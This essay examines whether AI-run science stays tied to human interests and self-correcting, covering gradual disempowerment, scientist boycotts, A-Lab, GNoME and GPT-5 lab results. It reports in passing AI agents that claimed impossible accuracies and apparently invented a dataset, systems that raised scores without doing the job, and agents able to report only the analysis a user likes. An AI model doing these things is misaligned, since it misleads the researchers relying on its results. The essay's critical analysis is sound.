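Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the underlying argument about the economy, culture and the state. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think these systems are fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. *Implicit alignment* arises because the systems rely on human labour and thought. They say implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

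Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is the state. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who are educated enough to earn and willing to pay. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and those people may refuse an order. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could put many governments in that position.

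The argument is that companies and governments hand work to AI because rivals who do so get ahead, and that each handover removes a reason to care what people want. Explicit controls then weaken too, because workers nobody needs have less to bargain with. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues mention research, alongside law, only as a domain for which "analogous arguments could be made". The argument for science is therefore a reconstruction, and they might not accept every step:

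1. Funders, companies and governments pay for research for their own reasons, which only partly match what people at large need.
2. Until now they could not get results without scientists and technicians.
3. Scientists can refuse a project, tell the public about it or redirect it from inside. They also fall ill and drink the local water, so they share many needs with patients and citizens.
4. Institutions have therefore had to offer work that enough scientists would do, which gave those needs some weight even where nobody voted for them.
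5. If AI systems can do the work, institutions no longer have to, and the weight disappears.

The last step assumes that dependence on scientists is falling. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that researchers are already shifting from creating work to curating what AI agents generate, and that they risk losing intellectual ownership while keeping the responsibility. Jimenez and colleagues in effect reply that scientists will remain essential, because somebody has to decide which possibilities matter and take responsibility for the direction of knowledge. That is a good reason to keep people in science, but it may not persuade a company that can get its product without them.

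The effect of scientists refusing to work on a project depends on how many it needs and how many have the right skills. Suppose a weapons project needs 50 physicists and 500 have the skills. More than 90% of them would have to refuse before the project ran short. If only 60 had the skills, 11 refusals would be enough. But if AI cut the number needed to five, 56 of those 60 would have to refuse. If the project needed no physicists, refusing would have no effect.

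One person is enough to leak a hidden hazard. If 100 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If five people know, the chance is about 5%.

Developers train AI systems to refuse some work too, but the developers then decide what the systems refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments might prefer AI officials partly because, if successfully controlled, they wouldn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

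### Biologists who paused and physicists who refused

In the early 1970s few laboratories could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of the biologists who could worried about creating dangerous microbes by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other molecular biologists published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976.

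The pause worked under favourable conditions. The field was small, its leaders agreed, and their interests overlapped with the public's, because laboratory staff would have been among the first to catch an escaped microbe. In a fully robotic laboratory, no staff would face that risk, but people living nearby still would. Even so, the biologists gave up only some experiments, for about seven months, and the conference organisers limited the agenda to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people.

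In the spring of 1985 the science office of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, began recruiting academics and received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell who opposed the programme responded with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept its money. By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed it at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). A year after the pledge drive began, 6,500 scientists had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 scientists in Britain had made a similar promise. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had inspired the programme, resigned from his weapons laboratory.

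Few scientific boycotts have had as much support as this one, but it didn't stop the research. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that both supporters and opponents of the programme thought the protests unlikely to cripple it. In a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists described in Physics Today (1986), opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one. Roughly a third of those with an opinion were therefore in favour, probably enough to staff a research programme. About 90 scientists, including a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined a committee that supported it. According to *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, Reagan's vision never became a working weapons system, but it did become a greatly expanded programme of the research that the signers had refused to do.

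But the signers also wanted to withhold their endorsement from the programme. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they warn that taking the money would lend their universities' names to a programme of "dubious scientific validity" while it was seeking support in Congress. Kogut writes in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the main reason for the boycott was the belief that the shield would raise the risk of nuclear war while offering "only imaginary protection". Scientists can withhold their approval even from work that machines do, so this kind of influence could survive automation as long as politicians care what physicists think.

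### Patients whom researchers needed

AIDS activists in the United States had stronger leverage, because nobody can run a drug trial without patients. In the late 1980s many trials excluded people who had taken other medicines or had abnormal test results. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, told a medical society in 1988 that patients were bribing their way into trials, sharing pills to dilute the risk of getting a placebo, and dropping out when they learned they were on one. He warned that if researchers kept forcing desperate people into trials, they would soon be unable to get valid results.

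Members of the activist group ACT UP studied science as well as protesting. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the US drug regulator's headquarters, and police arrested about 200. Mark Harrington, a freelance writer, listed the scientific terms he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. At a conference in Montreal in June 1989 the activists handed out their own research agenda. Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for the government's AIDS trials, filled its margins with objections but found many of its points sensible, and later invited activists into her working group.

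The same month, Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, backed the parallel track, an idea activists had developed for giving promising drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial while the trial continued. In October 1990 the New England Journal of Medicine published two articles calling for broader entry to trials. David Byar, a government statistician, was the lead author of one. He had argued that patients on other medicines needn't spoil a trial if researchers assigned the treatments at random. He died of AIDS the following year.

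This case fits the reconstructed argument better than the boycott does. Researchers listened partly because they needed volunteers who would follow the rules, and some of the people who changed the trials from inside faced the same danger as the patients. The activists changed their minds too. Jim Eigo, who had once seen no need for placebos, came to accept them in short trials that could settle an important question.

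The activists' gains were incomplete. In *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, Harrington (1993) recalls that they met a cold reception in November 1989 and went on to win votes on every committee of the government's trial network, but says that many of their original criticisms still applied in 1993.

Patients may keep this leverage longer than chemists do, because drugs designed by AI still have to be tested on people. But they have it only over drugs that reach a trial, so patients with disease 2 have none over compound B, which nobody plans to put in a trial.

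### How strong the tie has been

Scientists have also worked willingly against the public's interests. In 1954, four years after large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, US tobacco companies set up a research committee and hired a well-known geneticist to direct its science. It was not until 1996 that Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at one of the companies, told a television audience what that company knew about nicotine. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes, and people did all of that work. Weapons research has rarely lacked staff either. The US atomic bomb project continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in late 1944.

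Human scientists protect other people's interests only as far as they share those people's needs. A US study that began in 1981 tested aspirin on 22,000 doctors, all men, to see whether it prevents heart attacks, so it couldn't show whether aspirin would help women. Officials said that including women would have cost more. In 1989 Black and Latino patients made up 42% of adults with AIDS in the United States but 20% of participants in the government's trials. The activists weren't representative of patients either. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, 80% were men and 78% were white. Hardly any researcher in a rich country has feared catching sleeping sickness, and the manufacturer of eflornithine, which treats the disease, stopped making the drug while still employing many scientists.

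A defender can reply that boycotts and leaks are the visible part of the effect. If a company never proposes a project because it knows its chemists would walk out, there is no record of their influence. That is plausible, but it makes the size of the effect very hard to check. The cases above suggest that the need for scientists does tie science to human interests, but fairly weakly, and that it affects how scientists do research more than whether a determined funder gets it done. Losing this tie could still matter where stronger ones are missing, for example in a company that answers to no voters and whose products harm people who don't buy them.

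### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment omit most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback, but all of it makes the danger worse. In their account, the public hardly reacts and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

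Jedlička's alternative rests on social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people and institutions shape what a technology does. People interpret a new technology and act on that interpretation, whether or not it is accurate. They organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811–12 and as American screenwriters did when they struck over AI in 2023. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better at organising than textile workers were. Countries also differ, so the European Union might restrict a use of AI that the United States permits. People who expect a powerful AI could also react strongly enough to delay or prevent it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

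Such reactions have happened in science before. The biologists of 1974 acted before anyone was harmed. European funders could also require that humans direct the research they pay for, even if American companies automated theirs.

The defender's best answer is that much of this resistance works because its targets depend on the people resisting. The screenwriters' strike hurt the studios because the studios needed scripts. If researchers went on strike after their laboratory had automated their work, the main effect would be to save the laboratory their wages. Jedlička also concedes that the outcome of such conflicts is uncertain, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He warns against assuming that societies will escape this trap because they have escaped earlier ones.

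His critique is strong against the forecast that people will slide into powerlessness without much of a fight. It is weaker against the claim that, if institutions need scientists less, research will serve people less well unless people put something in the scientists' place. It also suggests that scientists who want rules for automated laboratories can bargain best while the laboratories still need them.

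80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, which stresses how uncertain the scenario is, lists a different objection, that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems may help them solve this one. An AI system could, for instance, ask millions of patients what they need, which no laboratory has ever done, but the laboratory's owner would still have to care about the answer.

### A loss that formal choice would not prevent

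Suppose a public funder has a panel of accountable people who choose 20 projects a year from 100 proposals. The experiments are accurate, human reviewers criticise the findings, and researchers can explain them. The funder then uses AI systems instead of scientists to write the proposals and run the projects, but keeps the panel, the reviewers and enough researchers to explain the results. On this view, the research will become less responsive to human interests, even though everything essential on the other four views is still in place.

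When scientists wrote the 100 proposals, perhaps 15 concerned illnesses whose treatments earn little money, because some scientists had met the patients or wouldn't work on anything else. AI systems that had learned from past successes might offer three. The panel has as much formal power as before, but it can fund at most three of these projects unless it asks for more. To ask, it has to know what is missing, and no scientist will threaten to resign if those projects are left out.

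Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government, where elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. The board would still have the authority to overrule them, but the financial losses would discourage it from doing so.

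Heidari and Mohseni would also object to a panel that approved every proposal, since human direction requires real authority to refuse. If the dependence view is right, there would be some loss even with a panel that reads every proposal and often says no. Researchers could test this roughly by following funders and companies that keep the same rules while AI does more of their research. They could count the projects that meet needs without earning revenue, and how often staff objections changed a project. Budgets and fashions change too, so a fall in either number wouldn't prove much by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the fall came first, and went furthest, where AI had replaced the most scientists. If the numbers held steady there, science's need for scientists would have protected people less than the dependence view implies.

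## Does experiment still correct errors when AI runs it?

If experiment keeps science accurate whoever runs it, automated laboratories should catch their own mistakes, or at least produce data that outsiders can use to catch them. Several groups have let AI systems run real experiments and have published enough detail for others to check their work. The most thoroughly disputed case is A-Lab, which a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built to make inorganic powders.

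### A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were compounds that calculations predicted would be stable. Models trained on the chemical literature proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots then mixed and heated the powders and measured the products with X-rays.

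Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on their arrangement. A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If the estimate was 50% or less, the system tried another recipe based on its records of earlier reactions.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the paper came out. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to reexamine all 43 claimed compounds, including two that A-Lab's team had made with human help. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

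| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure that the team fitted to the data differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the new arrangement rather than a known one | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common error concerns disorder. In many crystals, two similar metals share the same positions at random. A-Lab's targets often had the same ingredients as a known disordered crystal, but with each metal in its own fixed place. A powder with that arrangement would be a new compound, but chemists have to show that the metals are ordered.

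One target, a magnesium–nickel oxide, would have shown extra diffraction peaks if its metals were ordered. The peaks were missing, and the measured pattern matched a disordered oxide that chemists had studied for years. The team fitted the disordered structure to the data and still counted the target as made, which hid the evidence against its claim.

For other compounds, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the metals were in order. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, and X-rays scatter off electrons, so a crystal containing both gives almost the same pattern whether or not they are in order. If a chemist thinks there is a 10% chance that the metals are in order, a pattern that is equally likely under either arrangement leaves that chance at 10%, even if a robot repeats the measurement 1,000 times. Five of the claimed compounds were lead–antimony oxides related to Naples yellow,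 a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had no doubt that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team has since corrected the paper. The new version, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops "novel" from the title and claims success on 36 of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. It calls the targets "new to the lab", meaning absent from the training data, and counts a target as made even if it is partly disordered. In the copy on PubMed Central, a one-line summary under the corrected abstract still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

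The loop found better recipes for nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing at first. For a calcium iron phosphate, the system avoided by-products that had little tendency to react further, and the yield rose by about 70%. That phosphate is the only one of the 36 compounds in which Leeman and colleagues found none of the four errors. But the yields came from the same software that misread other patterns, so they are less certain than they look.

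A-Lab therefore gives the experimental view partial support. Leeman and colleagues found the errors by reanalysing A-Lab's own measurements, which they reconstructed from the published graphs, and a journal published their analysis just over three months after the original paper. Experimental data did correct the claim, but it took chemists who knew about disorder to do it, because the loop's software did not allow for the possibility that the metals were disordered.

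### A simulation in place of a test

Google DeepMind made a much larger claim in the same month. Its GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and the company listed 384,870 of them as stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

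Disorder was again the main trouble, and a little physics shows why. At a given temperature, atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is the energy, T is the temperature and S, the entropy, measures how many ways there are to arrange the atoms. When equal numbers of two metals mix at random, TS is about 0.076 electronvolts per mixed atom at 1,000°C. Suppose the ordered arrangement has an energy 0.02 electronvolts lower. At absolute zero TS vanishes and order wins, but in a furnace disorder wins by 0.056. GNoME's calculations effectively assume absolute zero, so they favour ordered crystals that chemists are unlikely ever to make.

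Cheetham and Seshadri confirmed this pattern without making any of the materials. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list cover about a third of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among real crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. About 11% of GNoME's entries contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium, which hardly anybody could use.

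They then picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal that matched each one, usually with higher symmetry. But even if a quarter of the list had no known counterpart, ten random entries would all have one about 6% of the time, so tens of thousands of the predictions could still be new. The critique shows that the list is unreliable but not that it is worthless, and finding out which entries are good will require making some of them.

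Experiment did correct one such prediction. Microsoft's MatterGen system predicted an ordered tantalum chromium oxide, but the compound was disordered when chemists made it. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, says that AI tools still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones, two years after the dispute over A-Lab began.

### A cheaper protein

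Unlike GNoME's predictions, the results of a project that OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had measurements behind them. The project worked on cell-free protein synthesis, an expensive way to make proteins in a tube from the contents of broken-up bacteria. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced a 40% cut in the cost.

GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a green fluorescent protein, and Ginkgo's robots made four copies of each and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next round. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. They scored each mixture by its cost per gram of protein produced. The best cost $422 per gram, against $698 for the best previous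 recipe.

In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its laboratory notes that supposedly identical samples differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Comparing copies reveals random errors but not errors that affect every copy, so A-Lab's software had no comparable sign of a problem. Repeating an X-ray scan would have given the same misleading pattern.

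The robots also did not measure exactly what the team wanted. The loop ran mostly in tiny wells, but reactions get more oxygen in larger tubes and make more protein there. Of the six best mixtures, the cheapest per gram in tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the wells, the lowest well yield of the six. The mixture that did best in the wells came fifth in the tubes. The six differed in the tubes by little more than the variation between repeats of the same mixture, so their exact order means little. Still, a team that relied only on the wells would probably have discarded its eventual winner. Ginkgo avoided this by retesting a varied set of good mixtures in tubes by hand.

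The 40% figure is harder to interpret than it looks because Ginkgo took the $698 from another group's paper instead of running that recipe alongside its own. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since the new mixture would still be about 25% cheaper if the old recipe's output were one standard deviation higher than reported and the new one's were one lower.

GPT-5 also wasn't responsible for all of the gain. After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. In the fourth round they gave GPT-5 internet access and the rival group's paper. Only $34 of the $276 saved per gram came from cheaper reagents. The rest came from using less extract and DNA per gram of protein, the two ingredients that staff had improved. The title of Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, puts the scientists first, which seems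 fair. A comparison group of people using the same new ingredients without GPT-5 would have shown how much the model added.

### Many analyses and one report

Ginkgo's team agreed in advance on what counted as success. Most research leaves more room for choice, such as which data to exclude or which other variables to adjust for. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of red cards in football and asked whether referees gave more of them to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't, though all of them were trying to answer honestly.

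An AI agent could run all 29 analyses in an afternoon and report whichever one its user would like best. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance cut-off is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 analyses, it is over 99%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true figures are lower, but they rise with every analysis, and AI makes it easy to run many.

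The agents that Nihar Shah's team tested did worse than this when they reported impossible accuracies and apparently invented a dataset. Two agents are too few to show how often this happens. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions in *AI Finds A Way*, but they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often it happens either. Some of the systems raised their score without doing the job. One hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cupboards. The cases do show that a rising score is weak evidence of success when the system can affect the measurement as well as the thing measured.

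AI-run research could suffer less from selective reporting than human research does. People forget or don't mention the analyses they abandoned, but an operator can record every analysis that an agent runs. A reader who learns that there were 100 can demand a much stricter significance cut-off, such as 0.05% instead of 5%. This only helps if companies release the records and somebody reads them.

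### The enzyme and the unpublished manuscripts

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, has a similar pattern.

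The pattern is the best-supported part of the claim, but Anthropic's researchers haven't worked out what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. His caution makes sense because the agents started from more than 200,000 enzymes, and a coincidence with odds of one in 10,000 would turn up about 20 times among that many. Only laboratory work can show whether the pattern has a function.

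Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said the group had not yet published its work. He also said it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

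The dispute affects how far to believe the finding, though most of the coverage has treated it as an argument about credit. Suppose each group had a 20% chance of being wrong about the pattern. If they worked independently, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If Claude's answer came partly from Mestre's drafts, there is only one finding, and the chance stays near 20%. An outside search of the training data for his drafts would probably do more to resolve whether the results were independent than further statements from either side.

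In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés, of Imperial College London, described an unsolved problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that proposes hypotheses. He didn't tell it the answer, which his team had spent most of a decade proving. Within two days Co-Scientist ranked that answer first out of five. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that Penadés, suspecting the company had seen his work, emailed to ask, and that it said no.

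### Good engineering and no answer

Unpublished research makes a good test because the AI system can't look up the answer, but somebody already knows it. Kirgis and colleagues call this method shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. They then asked the original authors to grade the results.

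The agents did all of the engineering without human help and had plenty of feedback, but they made no substantial progress on either question. This is a problem for the experimental view, because AI research should suit it better than almost any other field. The experiments are programs, so feedback comes quickly. Running an experiment properly is a different skill from choosing one whose outcome would bear on the question.

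Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one answer may be reluctant to accept another. Still, asking the authors seems better than sending AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers, who would know less about the problem and might be swayed by good prose.

### More ideas than tests

Google DeepMind calls its agents "conjecture machines" and argues that they have changed the balance between conjecture and refutation, the two halves of science in Popper's account. Conjectures now take little effort to produce, while refutations still need laboratories, materials and time. Computers can check some proofs in mathematics, but the company says that in most fields the gap between ideas and tests is widening.

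Crystal prediction is already far ahead of synthesis. *From prediction to realization* compares millions of predicted stable structures with several hundred that anyone has made. A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need more than 300 years to try every structure now on GNoME's stable list.

When people can test only a few ideas, a lot depends on which ones the AI ranks highest. In one encouraging example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two drugs, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. If Co-Scientist's three had been picked at random from the five, they would have included both effective drugs 30% of the time. The cell tests corrected errors by ruling out three drugs,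 including both of Peltz's, but they don't show that the AI is a better judge than he is.

Experiments on liver cells give results in days or weeks, while trials in patients take years. Ginkgo's loop completed six rounds in six months, but a drug programme that depended on five-year trials would need 30 years for the same number. Ecologists who restore a wetland may wait 20 years to learn whether it worked, and they have only one wetland. A climate projection for 2060 can't be fully tested until 2060. Until then, climate scientists check their models against the past, which is a real but weaker test because they already know what happened and can adjust a model until it fits.

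More computing doesn't speed up any of these tests. Companies will be tempted to use a quicker substitute, such as a simulation or a blood marker, and the GNoME list shows how an error in the substitute can spread through hundreds of thousands of predictions before anyone tries to make the materials. Automated laboratories will help where the chemistry is fast, but Google DeepMind itself says they suit only some fields and can't speed up cell growth.

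### How often human findings hold up

None of this shows that AI-run research is less reliable than human research, which has a poor record of its own. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. In cancer biology, Errington and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. The effects they measured were typically 85% smaller than the originals. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was false, since the second team may have made the mistake, but results this poor across three fields are hard to explain by mistakes in the repeats.

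The cancer project also found that the original papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking the scientists for more. Automated laboratories could do much better. Ginkgo's robots worked from a file that specified every mixture on every plate, so another laboratory with similar machines could run the same file. It would still need the same bacterial extract, which may be harder to copy than the file.

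Repeating an experiment may not catch a mistake in interpreting its data, a limit that matters especially for AI. A second laboratory that followed A-Lab's recipes would probably get the same powders and the same X-ray patterns, since Leeman and colleagues disputed A-Lab's interpretation of the patterns, not its measurements. The compounds would pass a replication test and still not be new. Any fair comparison would therefore need independent reanalysis of the data as well as new experiments.

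### A fair comparison

Researchers could settle much of this by having independent laboratories repeat findings from AI-run and human-run projects in the same field, matched for topic and difficulty. The laboratories should not know which findings came from machines, so somebody would first have to rewrite every claim in the same format, because the style would often reveal the source. A separate group would analyse the original raw data without seeing the conclusions.

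The comparison requires testing many findings. If 60% of human findings held up and 45% of AI findings did, researchers would need to test about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 of each, they could reliably detect only a gap as wide as 60% versus 32%. Testing findings in these numbers is feasible for small chemical reactions or online psychology experiments, but not for clinical trials, so the answer for medicine would remain uncertain for much longer.

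An easier test would measure error correction directly. An outside team could plant faults, such as a mislabelled reagent or a miscalibrated instrument, in an automated laboratory and a human one, then record how many each finds and how long it takes. It could also slip in samples whose identity it already knew. If somebody had put ordinary magnesium–nickel oxide through A-Lab's X-ray analysis and the software had reported a new compound, A-Lab's team would have learned about the problem before writing its paper.

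## Is AI one more scientific instrument?

Some people who expect AI to change science less than the headlines suggest are reassured by the history of scientific instruments. Scientists came to rely on lenses for some of their observing and on electronic detectors for much of their counting. They began using machines for arithmetic when "computer" still meant a person who did calculations, and later used software to sort their data. Each time, people went on doing science for human reasons. If AI is one more instrument, the same should happen again, provided scientists test it as carefully as they tested the others. One of the oldest ways to decide whether to trust a machine is to test it on something people already know.

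### The telescope and the microscope

Galileo built his first telescope in 1609 from vague descriptions of a Dutch device. According to the University of St Andrews, he raised its magnification from about three times to about 30. The telescope took over part of what eyes do, and anyone could check its views of things on Earth. In August 1609 Galileo let Venetian senators use it from a bell tower to spot ships long before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators could check what they saw by waiting for the ships to arrive.

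In January 1610 Galileo saw four moons circling Jupiter, and nobody could go there to check. Martin Horky, who attended a demonstration in Bologna, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonders on earthly objects but showed false stars in the sky. The objection was reasonable, because testing a telescope on ships doesn't show how its lenses treat points of light, and many scholars thought the heavens obeyed different laws. Wootton recounts in *Galileo's telescopes* that some scholars refused to look, and others looked but couldn't see what Galileo described.

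The moons' motion helped to settle the matter. A bad lens might produce spots, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unlikely to produce spots that move like a small planetary system. A letter that Famous Trials reproduces in *August 19, 1610* describes a critic who argued that the spots couldn't be planets because they always stayed near Jupiter, sometimes ahead of it and sometimes behind, which is how moons behave. According to Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly*, most people accepted Galileo's claims within nine months of publication. People still chose where to point the telescope and worked out what the spots were.

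The microscope was harder to check, because it shows things that nobody could see unaided. Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of tissues, banned it from his laboratory in 1800. In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking thinks this was sensible at the time. Scientists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether the globules they saw were real, and the globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument.

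Hacking then describes how his mentor Richard Skaer tested small dark dots that an electron microscope showed in blood platelets, expecting to prove that they were artefacts. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, then photographed the same squares using a fluorescent dye and a light microscope. The dots were in the same places. Since the two methods rely on unrelated physics, Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong, although nobody yet knew what the dots were.

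Hacking used the grid to answer a deeper doubt about microscopes. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that people could in principle travel to Jupiter to check a telescope, but nobody can shrink to the size of a cell to check a microscope. Hacking replied that people can shrink the object instead. Manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, reduce it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the same letters, which the makers know should be there because they drew them.

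Hacking adds that users needn't understand an instrument to trust it. Scientists first thought the field emission microscope showed shadows of molecules, then decided that diffraction produced the images, but still accepted the pictures. This supports counting AI as another scientific instrument. However, Hacking's main argument requires at least two unrelated methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers sometimes have only one.

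### Machines that throw data away

Particle physicists have handed the sorting of their data over to machines. In the early decades, people went through photographs of particle tracks by eye. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and the largest experiments can store data from only a few thousand of these crossings each second. A system called the *trigger* selects which to keep and permanently discards more than 99.9%. Its first stage makes each selection in a few millionths of a second.

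Physicists write the trigger's rules. One rule might keep any crossing that produces a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, with enough momentum. Every rule uses up storage, so the physicists argue over which to include. To measure how well a muon rule works, they use the Z boson, a known particle that sometimes decays into two muons. They collect decays in which the first muon alone made the trigger keep the crossing, then check whether the second would have done so too. If the second would have done so in 9,000 of 10,000 cases, the trigger catches such muons about 90% of the time, and physicists can correct their counts for the ones it misses.

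They also keep some crossings at random, but these can't reveal everything they lose. Suppose an experiment stores ten random crossings a second for ten million seconds, roughly a year of running. An unknown process that occurs in one crossing in a billion would happen 400,000 times, but the random sample would probably contain none of them. Physicists accept this risk because they chose the rules and know roughly what the rules leave out.

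Since 2024, the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has used a neural network in the first stage of its trigger, the system that selects which data to keep, to save unusual-looking beam crossings. Nobody wrote the network's criteria by hand, but physicists can measure how often it keeps crossings that produce known particles.

### A proof too long to read

Computer calculation caused a bigger argument when mathematicians used it in a proof. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions, and that a map containing any of these can't be the smallest one that needs five colours. If any map needed five colours, there would have to be a smallest one, so no map does. The list had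 well over a thousand entries, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them.

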